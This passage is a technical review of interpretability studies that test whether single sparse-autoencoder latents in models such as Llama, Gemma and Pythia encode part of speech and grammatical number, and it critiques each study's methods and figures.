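The team ran Llama-3-8B over GUM, an English treebank of 14,353 sentences and 252,284 tokens that includes academic writing, blogs, news and legal texts. They recorded the residual stream at layer 30, close to the model's output, and encoded it with the layer-30 SAE from EleutherAI's *sae llama 3 8b 32x* set. This SAE has 131,072 latents, of which 130,246 fired at least once in the treebank.

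When the tokenizer splits a word into several pieces, Bondielli and colleagues use only the latents on the first piece. The model processes text from left to right, so these latents are computed before it reaches the rest of the word. If the tokenizer split "kindness" into "kind" and "ness", the researchers would look for noun latents on "kind", before the model had processed the ending that makes the word a noun.

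For each tag, the team trained a probe to separate words with that tag from all other words. The probe is a logistic regression, which gives every latent j a weight βⱼ and computes a score from the activations aⱼ:

score = β₀ + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + …

A high score means that the word probably has the tag. An L1 penalty, like the one that keeps SAE activations sparse, pushes most of the weights to zero. The team then ranked the latents with positive weights from the largest weight down and calculated how many of them it takes to cover the tag:

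coverage(k) = share of the tag's words on which at least one of the top k latents fires

The size of a tag's group is the smallest k for which coverage reaches 95%. Suppose that a text contains five nouns, and that the four highest-ranked latents fire on them as follows:

| Rank | Fires on | Coverage up to this rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog, children | 0.4 |
| 2 | dog, house | 0.6 |
| 3 | idea, water | 1.0 |
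| 4 | dog, house, children | 1.0 |

The group for nouns would have three latents. But the latents ranked third and fourth together cover all five nouns, so two would have been enough. The procedure misses this pair because it can only add latents in order of weight. It also doesn't check whether a latent fires on words outside the tag. If the top-ranked latent fired on every word in the text, coverage would be 100% and the group would have one member, even though that latent would not distinguish nouns from other words.

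### How large the groups are

The following table shows the results at layer 30. The group sizes are calculated from two tables in the paper's appendix, which list the number of latents with a non-zero weight and the percentage of those in the group. The last two columns give results on a held-out part of the treebank.

| Tag | Latents with non-zero weight | Group size | Coverage on held-out text | Distinctiveness |
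|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 10,043 | 34 | 0.949 | 0.336 |
| Verb | 7,404 | 52 | 0.952 | 0.303 |
| Adjective | 8,877 | 81 | 0.944 | 0.305 |
| Adverb | 5,218 | 72 | 0.960 | 0.217 |
| Proper noun | 5,252 | 60 | 0.973 | 0.273 |
| Interjection | 1,010 | 38 | 0.924 | 0.093 |
| Adposition | 6,511 | 16 | 0.981 | 0.350 |
| Auxiliary | 2,651 | 28 | 0.952 | 0.301 |
| Pronoun | 2,623 | 20 | 0.970 | 0.225 |
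| Determiner | 2,647 | 11 | 0.977 | 0.350 |
| Subordinating conjunction | 3,762 | 17 | 0.976 | 0.224 |
| Coordinating conjunction | 645 | 4 | 0.976 | 0.261 |
| Numeral | 1,001 | 12 | 0.994 | 0.345 |
| Particle | 1,694 | 8 | 0.993 | 0.317 |
| Punctuation | 2,129 | 7 | 0.949 | 0.333 |
| Symbol | 460 | 26 | 0.889 | 0.299 |
| X (other) | 916 | 82 | 0.727 | 0.122 |

The first six tags are open classes, which easily gain new words. The next eight are closed classes, whose members are largely fixed. Coordinating conjunctions, for example, include "and", "or" and "but". Adpositions in English are mostly prepositions. The groups for open classes average 56 latents, and those for closed classes average 14.5. Coverage barely drops on held-out text except for symbols and X, which are rare.

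The 17 groups contain 498 different latents, about 0.4% of the dictionary, and 12% of these belong to more than one group. To measure how well these latents identify word class, the team trained one classifier to choose among all 17 tags using only them. In cross-validation, where each part of the text in turn serves as test material, the classifier chose the right tag for 87% of words. Its macro F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall averaged over the tags, was 0.76. This average gives rare tags as much weight as common ones. The paper also reports a higher accuracy of 89% and a higher macro F1 of 0.81, but these come from 177,410 tokens, about 70% of the treebank, and probably include some of the classifier's training text.

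Accuracy fell to 69% when the team replaced half of the 498 latents with random ones, and to 24% when it replaced all of them. The selected latents clearly matter, although random latents are a weak control here too, since most of them seldom fire. The team also lowered the 95% threshold until the classifier had about a third as many latents, which reduced accuracy by only about five percentage points. Much of each group therefore adds little to the prediction.

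### Other tags set off the same groups

To check exclusivity, Bondielli and colleagues also counted how often each group fires on words with other tags. They write M(c, c′) for the share of words with tag c on which at least one latent from the group for c′ fires. From these shares they calculate a distinctiveness score for each tag:

D(c) = M(c, c) / sum of M(c, c′) over all 17 groups

If every group fired equally often on every word, D would be 1/17, or about 0.06. The mean over the tags is 0.27, well above this baseline but far from 1. For nouns, D is 0.336 and M(c, c) is 0.949, so an average of 0.949/0.336 = 2.8 groups fire on each noun, and at most one of them is the group for nouns. About ten of the 17 groups fire on an average interjection.

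D compares the different groups that fire on one tag's words, so it does not measure a group's precision. The team says that a D of 1 would mean that a group fires only on its own tag. But if the interjection group fired on every word in the treebank, interjections could still have a D of 1, as long as no other group fired on them. The false alarms would lower the scores of all the other tags instead.

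The team did calculate precision on a second, much smaller set of sentences that they wrote themselves. These place 160 nouns and 20 verbs in simple frames such as "I see the dog", "There is a dog" and "I walk", sometimes with an added adjective, adverb or full stop. Averaged over the frames, recall was 0.94 and precision 0.19. For every group that fired on a word with the right tag, about four fired on a word with the wrong one. Some of these false alarms are unrelated to grammar, because some latents fire on whatever token comes first, usually "I" in these sentences. When the team put "1." in front of a sentence, the latents that had fired on "I" fired on "1" instead. The paper does not report precision without these latents.

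Many of the other errors make linguistic sense. The group for adjectives often fires on nouns, which can modify other nouns like adjectives do. The group for subordinating conjunctions overlaps with the one for adpositions, since words like "after" and "since" can be either. Verbs overlap with nouns in pairs like "to drink" and "the drink". GUM's annotators tag "like", "well" and "God" as interjections when speakers use them that way, so a latent that simply fires on the word "well" would appear to confuse interjections with adverbs.

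### Latents for word classes or for words?

A probe could reach a high score by memorising which tag each word usually has. To test this, the team gave every word a random tag, the same one at each occurrence, and trained the probe again. The retrained probe reached an accuracy of 0.54 and a macro F1 of 0.42, compared with 0.88 and 0.97 for the real tags. The 0.97 must be a mistake, since a table in the same paper gives 0.78. It is probably 0.79 with the digits reversed, which would fit the gap of 34 to 37 points that the team describes.

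From this gap, Bondielli and colleagues conclude that the identity of the word plays a minor role. Their own comparison with other probes makes that doubtful:

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Residual stream at layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Token embeddings (layer 0) | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The paper doesn't specify whether the probe in the top row used the whole dictionary or the selected 498 latents. But it does say that the probe used about eight times fewer features than the raw vectors, which have 4,096 entries. That suggests the probe used the 498 latents, since 4,096/498 is about 8.2.

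A token embedding is the vector that the model assigns to a token before processing any of the surrounding words, so it is the same for "drink" in "to drink" and "the drink". Yet embeddings predict the tags exactly as well as the SAE latents do. This may be because a word's most frequent tag is usually right, whatever the context. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) reported that always choosing that tag was right 91.6% of the time in English. Their texts and tags were different, so the figure is only a rough guide.

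The random tags don't rule out this explanation. Embeddings place "cat" near "dog" because the two words occur in similar contexts, so a probe that learns to label "dog" as a noun will tend to label "cat" correctly too. Random tags have no such pattern to learn. The gap therefore shows that the latents group similar words, which is more than memorisation, but it does not show that they respond to a word's role in its sentence. A better test would score the probe only on words such as "drink" and "since", which occur with two tags.

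### Why do open classes have larger groups?

Studies of individual neurons found the difference between open and closed classes before SAE studies did. Dalvi and colleagues trained probes on the neurons of translation and language models that predate today's transformers, and found that verbs were spread over many more neurons than determiners or coordinating conjunctions. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reported that the particle "to" and interjections took fewer neurons than plural proper nouns. The same contrast among latents suggests that it comes from the word classes themselves or from ranking units by their probe weights.

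Bondielli and colleagues attribute the contrast between determiners and adjectives mainly to lexical variety, and explicitly reject the interpretation that models represent determiners more abstractly than adjectives. A class with a handful of unchanging words needs only one latent for each word form, and none of these latents has to represent the class itself. In the study's sentences, the latents for determiners produced a single activation value when the determiner was always "the". Their activation varied only in frames that alternated between "a" or "an" and no determiner.

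This is a sensible caution, but lexical variety cannot be the whole explanation. Nouns are the largest word class in English, yet their group has 34 latents, fewer than those for verbs, adjectives, adverbs or proper nouns. The tag X has the largest group of all with only 331 tokens. An appendix repeats the analysis at layers 2 and 15, and there the contrast between nouns and adpositions changes completely:

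| | Layer 2 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 12 | 38 | 34 |
| Adposition | 71 | 35 | 16 |

The number of English prepositions is the same in every layer, so if group size depended on the number of word forms, adpositions should have a small group in layer 2 too, where the activations are still close to the embeddings. Since a dozen or so prepositions account for most uses, a group of 71 looks like a result of the ranking. The noun group in layer 2 is also less impressive than its size suggests. Mean distinctiveness in that layer is only 0.15, compared with 0.27 in layer 30, and a few latents that fire on many words will cover the nouns quickly.

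### The best single latent

Bondielli and colleagues come closest to identifying one latent per tag when they list the latents with the largest weights. For determiners, latent 75751 has a weight of about 5.5, far above the rest. One latent also has a clearly larger weight than the others for punctuation (5.5), coordinating conjunctions (4.3), pronouns (2.7) and verbs (2.2). Verbs are the only open class with such a latent. The largest weights for adjectives, proper nouns and adverbs are between 0.7 and 0.8, and none stands out.

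However, a latent's weight does not show how well it matches a part of speech, because the weight depends partly on the scale of the activations. A latent that is usually active at 0.5 needs twice the weight of one active at 1 to change the score by the same amount. The paper does not report precision or recall for the leading latents on their own, so the first of the 11 latents in the determiner group might cover 90% of determiners or only 20%. The results for adjectives make a single latent unlikely, but the paper does not settle the question for determiners, punctuation or coordinating conjunctions.

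A more direct method is to restrict the probe to k units, starting with k = 1, and measure how well it does. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues did this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) for neurons rather than latents, with 16 part-of-speech tags and seven Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They reduced k from 256 to 1 by repeatedly discarding the neurons with the smallest weights and retraining the probe. For small k, they also used an algorithm that finds the best combination of k neurons from a preselected set, which avoids the problem of the two overlooked latents in the example above. To their surprise, the number of neurons needed for parts of speech hardly changed with model size.

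In the largest model Gurnee and colleagues studied, one neuron fires on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on some participles that modify nouns, so it has high recall but low precision for "passive verb". Another fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passives or certain participles, so it has high precision but low recall for "verb". Gurnee and colleagues take such cases as a warning that a model may divide language differently from grammarians. They also give two possible explanations for why several neurons might identify a category well when a single neuron does not. Each neuron may respond to many unrelated things, so that only the combination identifies the category, or each may represent one part of the category, such as infinitives or passives.

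Scores from such probes also depend on how common the category is in the test data. On average, about 20% of the examples in Gurnee and colleagues' part-of-speech data had the tag in question. Suppose a unit fires on 90% of coordinating conjunctions and 5% of other words. If 20% of the words are conjunctions, its precision is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.04) = 0.82. In the GUM text that the team tagged with its classifier, conjunctions make up 3.3% of the words, so the same unit's precision would be 0.38.

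Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, applied the single-unit test to SAE latents, using layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. They looked for the best latent for each of seven tags: "to", prepositions and subordinating conjunctions (which share a tag), determiners, coordinating conjunctions, plural nouns, personal pronouns and the possessive ending. All but plural nouns are closed classes or single forms, so the test leaves out most of the hard cases. The scores, which the paper plots but doesn't list, vary with how the SAE is trained. The paper compared Matryoshka SAEs that gave different weight to the small inner dictionaries. In its probing tests, the best single latents scored higher when these dictionaries had somewhat less weight than in a standard Matryoshka SAE, and they also outperformed those of an ordinary SAE. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes another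 design, in which one part of the dictionary captures context and meaning while the other clusters by part of speech and can recover syntactic information on its own. A result from a single SAE, like that of Bondielli and colleagues, may therefore reflect the SAE as much as Llama.

Some single latents seem to match word classes broader than any of the 17 tags. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines latents that fire on an unusually large share of tokens, and compares them with part-of-speech tags on about 200,000 tokens of the Brown Corpus, an older collection of American English. It measures how well a tag predicts whether a latent fires, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since both tag and latent are either on or off, the AUC is the average of the share of tokens where the latent fires that are in the category and the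 share of tokens where it doesn't fire that are outside the category. Many of these latents in early layers have an AUC of about 0.8. The best predictors are a broad class of "meaningful words" and a class that combines nouns with proper nouns, while "verb" predicts less well. An AUC of 0.8 leaves many errors, but it suggests that some of the distinctions with a latent of their own may be coarser than noun, verb and adjective.

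None of the probing results shows that a model uses these latents. Bondielli and colleagues changed no activations, and they warn against reading probe weights as causes. This is a particular concern at layer 30, because latents so late in a model may relate more to the next word than to the current one, a pattern Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found in Gemma-2. A latent that fires on "the" might indicate that a noun phrase has begun and a noun should follow, in which case "determiner" would be the wrong name for it. Comparing "the" with "my" would be a simple check, because Universal Dependencies tags "the" as a determiner and "my" as a pronoun, but both lead the reader to expect a noun. A latent for the expected noun should fire on both words, and a latent for determiners only on "the".

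## Is grammatical number carried by one latent?

Number, the contrast between singular and plural, is easier to test than word class because it affects what the model predicts next. If a latent on the subject carries number, changing it should change which verb form is more likely. In Pythia-70M, about eight latents mark nouns as plural. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8B, one latent clearly has the largest effect. But when other words separate the noun from its verb, changing that latent only partly shifts the probabilities toward the other form.

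### Which latents matter for agreement?

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for all the latents that influence subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the embeddings, the output of every attention block and MLP, and the residual stream after every layer. Their sentences stop just before the verb and have four structures: a simple subject ("the parents"), a subject with a prepositional phrase ("the secretaries near the cars"), a subject with a relative clause ("the athlete that the managers like"), and a subject inside such a clause ("the athlete that the managers"). Each sentence is paired with one that differs only in the subject's number.

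Activation patching between the two sentences gives a latent's effect. For "the teacher" and "the teachers", the model's preference between the verb forms is m = log P(are) − log P(is), and the latent's effect is:

effect = m(latent patched) − m(unpatched)

The 19 SAEs have over 600,000 latents in total, too many to patch one by one, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects. The simplest estimate multiplies the change in a latent's activation by the gradient, the rate at which m responds to a tiny change in that activation. A single calculation gives the gradients for all latents. The estimate works well in most of the model but underestimates effects in the earliest layers, so the team used gradients from ten points between the two activations. They kept everything whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold and called the result a circuit.

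To evaluate a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured how much of the preference remained:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m(nothing) is the preference when every component has its average value. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference. Averaged over the four structures, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the preference, but accounting for half of it took about 1,500 neurons. However, the team's case-study circuit, which covers agreement across a relative clause, has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

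These circuits have a separate node for each position in the sentence where a latent matters, so a latent that matters on two words counts twice. Other nodes are the SAEs' reconstruction errors, each a whole vector that nobody has interpreted. When Marks and colleagues removed the errors of the residual-stream SAEs, the model's performance dropped severely. The post *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* describes a similar drop in Gemma-2-2b. The faithfulness test starts at layer 2 because components in earlier layers respond to specific words and may not carry over to new ones. It therefore gives little evidence of how well the circuit detects the number of new nouns.

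Later work has also weakened the comparison with neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed only about 100 neurons to control agreement on the same benchmark. Part of the difference probably comes from how a neuron is defined. Marks and colleagues included the coordinates of the residual stream, which have no particular reason to mean anything, while Arora and colleagues used only the units inside the MLPs. Circuit size also depends on the search method. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* reports that training a mask to keep or drop each latent produced smaller circuits than setting thresholds on estimated effects. Circuit size is therefore a poor guide to how many latents a phenomenon needs.

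### Measuring the preference for singular verbs

A circuit for agreement also includes latents for verbs and for the beginnings of clauses. Solinsky and Pakhomov asked specifically which latents mark a noun's number and how much each one shifts the choice of verb. They used three of the four sentence sets from Marks and colleagues, omitting the one with simple subjects. They added 200 pairs with longer relative clauses, which they generated with ChatGPT and edited by hand.

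Testing only "is" against "are" would be risky, because "is" also introduces the progressive ("is eating"), and a latent for the progressive could look like one for number. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore measured the preference over 367 verbs. They required both forms of each verb to be single tokens in Pythia's vocabulary, and they excluded words like "houses" that are often nouns. For each verb, the score starts from the log ratio of the two forms:

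ln(P(singular form) / P(plural form))

The model is unreliable on very improbable verbs. After "the dogs that the cat sees", it gives "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct "shoot" only 0.00005. Each log ratio is therefore weighted by −1/ln(P), where P is the total probability of the two forms. The weight is 0.11 for "shoot", compared with 0.72 for a verb with a total probability of 0.25. Two further factors reduce the score if an edit changes the probability of a given verb or of verbs in general, so an edit that only disrupts the model does not count as a change of number.

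Solinsky and Pakhomov chose which latents to test by comparing each latent's values in the singular and plural sentences using Cliff's delta. If every plural value is paired with every singular value, Cliff's delta is the share of pairs in which the plural value is higher minus the share in which it is lower. It is 1 or −1 if the two sets of values do not overlap, and 0 if neither tends to be higher. They required a delta above 0.7 or below −0.7. Without ties, this means that the same grammatical number has the higher value in more than 85% of pairs.

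One latent in an MLP shows why this filter is necessary. When the researchers raised its value on the last word of phrases like "the man that the dog sees", it strongly promoted plural verbs. In the unedited model, its value on that word depended on whether "dog" was singular or plural, but the next verb has to agree with "man". Although the latent could produce a plural verb, the model did not use it for this kind of agreement.

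Gradients were less reliable here than in the study by Marks and colleagues. Solinsky and Pakhomov initially used them to shortlist latents, but in sentences where the verb agrees with the noun inside the relative clause, the shortlist missed two plural latents that had strong effects. In the embedding layers of Gemma and Llama, gradients failed to identify important latents, so they patched all 16,384 latents in the Gemma SAE and all 32,768 in the Llama SAE.

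### How far does one latent shift the verb?

For each latent that passed, the researchers took a plural sentence, gave the latent on the subject noun its value from the singular partner, and measured the verb preference B again. The latent's singularizing strength is:

strength = (B patched − B plural) / (B singular − B plural)

A strength of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a strength of 1 means it gave the plural sentence the same score as the singular one. Suppose the score B is 2 for the singular sentence and −1 for the plural one. If patching the plural sentence raises its score to 0.68, the strength is 1.68/3 = 0.56. The pluralizing strength is calculated the same way in the opposite direction, so a pluralizing strength of 0.26 would lower the singular sentence's score only from 2 to 1.22.

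The table gives results for SAEs trained on the embeddings, so these latents depend only on the token. It includes every latent that Solinsky and Pakhomov list, and they list only latents with a strength above 0.2 in at least one direction. The sums were calculated for this report.

| Model | What separates noun and verb | Latents | Strongest latent, to singular / to plural | Sum, to singular / to plural |
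|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | Relative clause | 3 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 1.12 / 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-2b | Prepositional phrase | 1 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.47 / 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2b | Nothing | 2 | 1.10 / 0.37 | 1.74 / 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Relative clause | 2 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.67 / 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prepositional phrase | 2 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.54 / 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Nothing | 3 | 0.88 / 0.96 | 1.53 / 1.60 |
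| Pythia-70M | Relative clause | 8 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 3.60 / 0.79 |
| Pythia-70M | Prepositional phrase | 8 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 3.53 / 0.93 |
| Pythia-70M | Nothing | 7 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 3.70 / 0.48 |

"Nothing" refers to subjects inside a relative clause, such as "the dogs" in "the man that the dogs", where the verb follows immediately. For each model, the strongest latent is the same in all three rows.

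Llama comes closest to having a single latent for number. When the verb directly follows the noun, that latent shifts the verb preference 88% of the way to singular and 96% of the way to plural. With a relative clause in between, the figures are 46% and 69%. Gemma's strongest latent overshoots towards singular when the verb is next to the noun, so the patched plural sentences favour singular verbs slightly more than the real singular sentences do. It never shifts the preference more than 37% of the way to plural. These figures measure only causal effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov do not report how many plural nouns each latent covers or how often it fires on other words.

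In Pythia, the singularizing strengths for the relative-clause set add up to 3.6. If the latents' effects were separate and additive, patching all eight would move the preference more than three times the distance from plural to singular. That is implausible, so the effects must overlap. The researchers define a latent's value as the dot product of the activation vector and the latent's decoder direction, which helps explain the overlap. Suppose that the vectors for "men" and "man" differ by Δ, that later layers use the component along Δ to determine number, and that a patch moves the vector along the decoder direction until the dot product has its new value. A latent whose direction is at an angle θ to Δ then closes a share cos²θ of the gap. These shares add up to at most 1 if the directions are at right angles to one another, but eight directions that are each 48 degrees from Δ would each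 close 45% of the gap, for a total of 3.6. Pythia's eight latents may therefore all approximate one plural direction.

This simple model can't be the whole explanation, because it predicts the same strength in both directions. Pythia's eight latents have an average singularizing strength of 0.45 and an average pluralizing strength of 0.10. Removing one plural latent therefore does much more than adding one, as if a plural verb required nearly all eight. If any one latent were sufficient, removing one would change little, because seven would remain, and adding one would change a lot. Llama tends toward this pattern when other words separate the noun and verb. Patching all eight of Pythia's latents together would show how much of the preference they account for, but the published strengths are for single latents.

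### Plurals of people, objects and art

Solinsky and Pakhomov listed the tokens on which some of Pythia's plural latents have the highest values, to find out how these latents differ. The top tokens for one latent are mostly words for people and organisations, such as "men", "children", "workers" and "companies". For another, they are mostly words for concrete objects, such as "lamps", "trucks" and "batteries". For a third, they are what Solinsky and Pakhomov call a rather peculiar mixture of art, learning, faith and communication, including "songs", "poets", "churches" and "emails".

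The latent for people can't just be responding to a final "s", since its top tokens include "men", "women", "children" and "people". Spelling may play some part in the art latent, whose top tokens include the surnames "Davies" and "Richards", which end in "s" but aren't plural. However, they also include "Music", which isn't plural and doesn't end in "s".

The latents also divide nouns less neatly than these labels suggest. "Teachers", "artists", "dancers" and "performers" appear on the lists for both people and art, and "ghosts" appears on the lists for both objects and art. The strengths suggest even more overlap. In the relative-clause set, the latents for people and objects both have a singularizing strength of 0.53, yet the subjects in the published examples are nearly all people or animals, such as "the athlete" and "the man". If that is true of the whole set, the object latent must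 also have a substantial value on plurals for people. As with the Arabic script latent, a list of the strongest cases makes a latent look more selective than it is.

The plurals of "lamp" and "poet" belong to the same grammatical category, but "the lamps" and "the poets" usually have different continuations. A latent that combines number with a type of meaning might therefore help a language model predict the next word. It would also be easy to misidentify. Marks and colleagues had people describe latents and noticed that the descriptions often named a topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns like plural nouns. Someone who saw only "workers", "companies" and "voters" might call the latent "society" without checking whether it tracks number.

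Meaning does not explain all of Pythia's plural latents. In the first MLP, two of them have almost the same effects on all later latents, and two latents for plural verbs in the last attention block are always active together. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs split what should have been one latent. This would be feature splitting, or something close to it, and would not be evidence of how the model handles the plural.

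### Is the singular just the absence of the plural?

A grammar can encode number with a binary system, which marks each noun as singular or plural, or a privative system, which marks only one value and leaves the other as the default. English nouns look privative, since "dogs" has an ending and "dog" has none. Linguists call the plural the marked form in such cases.

Solinsky and Pakhomov argue that all three models have a privative representation. Almost every number latent they found in the embeddings is high for plurals and low for singulars. The only exception in the table is a Llama latent that is high for singulars, which appeared only when the noun was directly before the verb and had a strength of 0.32 in both directions. The longest sentences also yielded noun latents that are high for singulars in Pythia, but these are not in the table.

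The design of an SAE can bias the answer. The constant vector in its reconstructions can absorb whatever most tokens have in common. If singular nouns are close to the average, the SAE may be able to reconstruct them without a latent for the singular, even if the model represents it. The argument also depends on a latent's value never being meaningfully below zero. Solinsky and Pakhomov acknowledge that negative values are fairly common when they measure latents with dot products. If singular nouns had clearly negative values on a plural latent, the model would be marking both numbers, at opposite ends of one scale.

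Evidence from neurons avoids the first of these problems. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) identifies ten neurons in Pythia-1b that respond to the subject's number and influence the verb. These neurons are highly active on plural subjects, but only about as active on singular subjects as on words that are not nouns, which is what we would expect from a privative system. Early in training, before they learn agreement, the Pythia models in the study also predict the singular verb whatever the subject is. This fits a singular default, although it may only mean that singular verb forms are more common in the training text.

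Verbs differ from nouns, which are marked only in the plural. Pythia has a latent that promotes singular verbs such as "has", "says" and "includes", and another that promotes plural verbs, including a few in other languages. According to Solinsky and Pakhomov, the singular latent is active by default, and plural nouns affect the verb mainly by suppressing that latent.

They connect the plural mark on nouns with a general tendency in human languages and with experiments in which plural nouns caused more brain activity than singular ones. English spelling could explain the asymmetry just as well. A final "s" usually marks the plural on nouns and the singular on verbs, which is roughly the pattern in the latents. All the sentences in the study are English, so its results can't show which explanation is right. Italian would be a useful comparison because its nouns usually have an ending in both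 the singular and the plural, as in "ragazzo" and "ragazzi".

### From the noun to the verb

The plural latents are active on the noun, but the model predicts the verb at a later token. Solinsky and Pakhomov traced the information between these tokens by patching a latent on the noun and measuring latents further on with the same strength formula. For example, setting a plural latent in the first MLP to its singular value moved a plural-verb latent on the last word an average of 75% of the way to its own singular value.

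They found two routes. In the direct route, attention copies the number from the subject to the last word before the verb. The indirect route goes through the word immediately after the subject, such as "that" in "the dogs that the woman sees". At that word, a singular latent and a plural latent have opposite effects on a third latent, which promotes plural verbs. This route works in part by removing suppression. The singular latent normally suppresses the third latent, but a plural subject suppresses the singular latent. Marks and colleagues had also found two pathways in Pythia-70M, and the second uses latents that detect the start of a phrase or clause after the subject. Their circuits for prepositional phrases and relative clauses share over 85% of their latents, so the model seems to handle both structures in much the same way.

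The indirect route also causes mistakes. After a plural subject, its plural-verb latent is active on every word of the relative clause, including words that should be followed by a singular verb. In "the lawyers that the minister", the next verb belongs to "minister", but the latent is still active because the main-clause subject, "lawyers", is plural, and it pushes the model towards a plural verb. Removing the latent from the last word of such sentences increased the model's preference for singular verbs.

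To make a verb agree with its subject, the model has to determine which noun is the subject as well as whether that noun is singular or plural. In an attention head, identifying the subject depends on query and key vectors, which control how much information each token takes from every earlier one. Solinsky and Pakhomov also trained SAEs on these vectors and removed one latent at a time in a head that carries 56% of the influence of the plural-noun latent on the plural-verb latent. Removing a latent cut that influence by more than half in 11.04% of cases, compared with 11.62% for random directions. They abandoned these SAEs, and no study discussed here has found a latent that the attention mechanism uses to identify the subject.

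The transfer of number looks simpler when researchers search for number directly. Yao and colleagues reduced much of the agreement mechanism in Pythia-1b to 18 neurons and one attention head: ten neurons on the subject, the head that copies the number, and eight neurons that affect the verb. They measured the effect of patching with essentially the strength formula above. On sentences with a prepositional phrase, patching the whole circuit shifted the preference 83% of the way to the other number. They then used sentence pairs to learn which single direction in the head's output best carries the number. Patching this direction alone shifted the preference 71% of the way, about as far as patching the head's full 256-dimensional output (68%). Patching the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect.

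The direction is not necessarily an SAE latent, because the researchers found it by training on examples of the contrast they were looking for. An SAE trained on the same head might or might not have a latent that points that way. The sentence pairs differ only in number, which has two values in English, so one dimension is enough in principle to tell them apart. Still, the result fits the idea that Pythia-70M's eight plural latents are close to a common direction. Several units can detect the plural on different nouns while the information they pass to the verb has a single dimension.

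### Do larger models need fewer number latents?

Solinsky and Pakhomov found seven or eight number latents per sentence set in Pythia-70M but only one to three in Gemma and Llama. They are optimistic because this suggests that their method will get easier to use as models grow. If larger models do represent number with fewer latents, the claim of one latent per phenomenon might fail in Pythia but hold in the largest models.

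The evidence for this is limited because it comes only from the embedding layers of three models, which differ in design and training data. The results show no sign of a trend between Gemma, with two billion parameters, and Llama, with eight billion, so the comparison is between one very small model and two larger ones. Embeddings also can't show how a model handles nouns like "deer", whose number depends on the surrounding words.

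The SAEs also differ in size. Solinsky and Pakhomov point out that they searched the larger models with larger SAEs, which should have revealed more latents. But those models also have longer vectors, with 2,304 dimensions in Gemma and 4,096 in Llama, so their SAEs have about seven and eight latents per dimension, respectively. Pythia's embedding SAE has sixteen per dimension if it has 8,192 latents, like the other Matryoshka SAEs they trained on Pythia's layers. Pythia may have more plural latents partly because its SAE is larger relative to its vectors, which could cause more feature splitting.

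A third difficulty is that the cut-off of 0.2 may exclude many weak latents. In the prepositional-phrase set, the only Gemma latent above it shifts the preference 47% of the way to singular and 25% of the way to plural. The rest of the effect could come from many latents that each have a strength of 0.05, in which case Gemma would have more number latents than Pythia. A fairer test would be to train SAEs with the same number of latents per dimension on Pythia models of different sizes, and to add up the weak effects too.

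Tracking a single model through training provides better evidence that number can become more concentrated. Yao and colleagues followed Pythia-1b and ten runs of Pythia-410m throughout training. The models learned agreement within the first 2% of training, and their accuracy changed little after that. At each stage, the researchers counted how many neurons on the subject it took to account for at least half of the effect on the verb. In most runs, this count fell until about halfway through training, but the decline was uneven. In Pythia-1b, the count was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. In two runs of Pythia-410m, it rose again where training had briefly become unstable.

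*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) follows latents through training using crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on several stages of a model at once so that each latent can be compared across stages. It finds that latents for low-level patterns fade during training, while detectors of grammatical patterns emerge and strengthen by 286 billion tokens. Two of the early latents fire on the word endings "-ans", as in "vans", and "-ists", as in "elitists", and both have most of their influence in the first four billion tokens. This shift from spelling towards grammar would fit a model that learns separate plural endings first and a more general plural later, but these examples don't show several plural latents merging into one.

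## Is there a latent for ungrammaticality or for sentence structure?

The number latents help a model follow one grammatical rule. A model might also have more general latents, such as one that fires whenever a sentence breaks any grammatical rule, or one that marks a noun as the subject or object of its clause. A search across six models found almost no evidence of a latent for broken rules. Latents for subjects, objects and clause endings seem to exist, and changing them changes which reading of an ambiguous sentence a model favors.

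### The search for a violation detector

In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó looked for latents that respond to grammatical violations. They start from a theory by Jennifer Hu and colleagues in which a sentence's probability depends on two hidden variables, the message it conveys and whether it is grammatical. If a model works like this, it might have latents that fire on a violation and lower the sentence's probability. BLiMP's minimal pairs suit the search because the two sentences in each pair convey roughly the same message.

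The researchers divide BLiMP into 13 phenomena. Their models are GPT-2 small, three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 (270 million to 4 billion parameters) and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (2 and 9 billion). In each model they used existing SAEs for the residual stream at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth. They ranked every latent j by how much more it fires on the ungrammatical sentences:

Φⱼ = average over pairs and tokens of [zⱼ(ungrammatical) − zⱼ(grammatical)]

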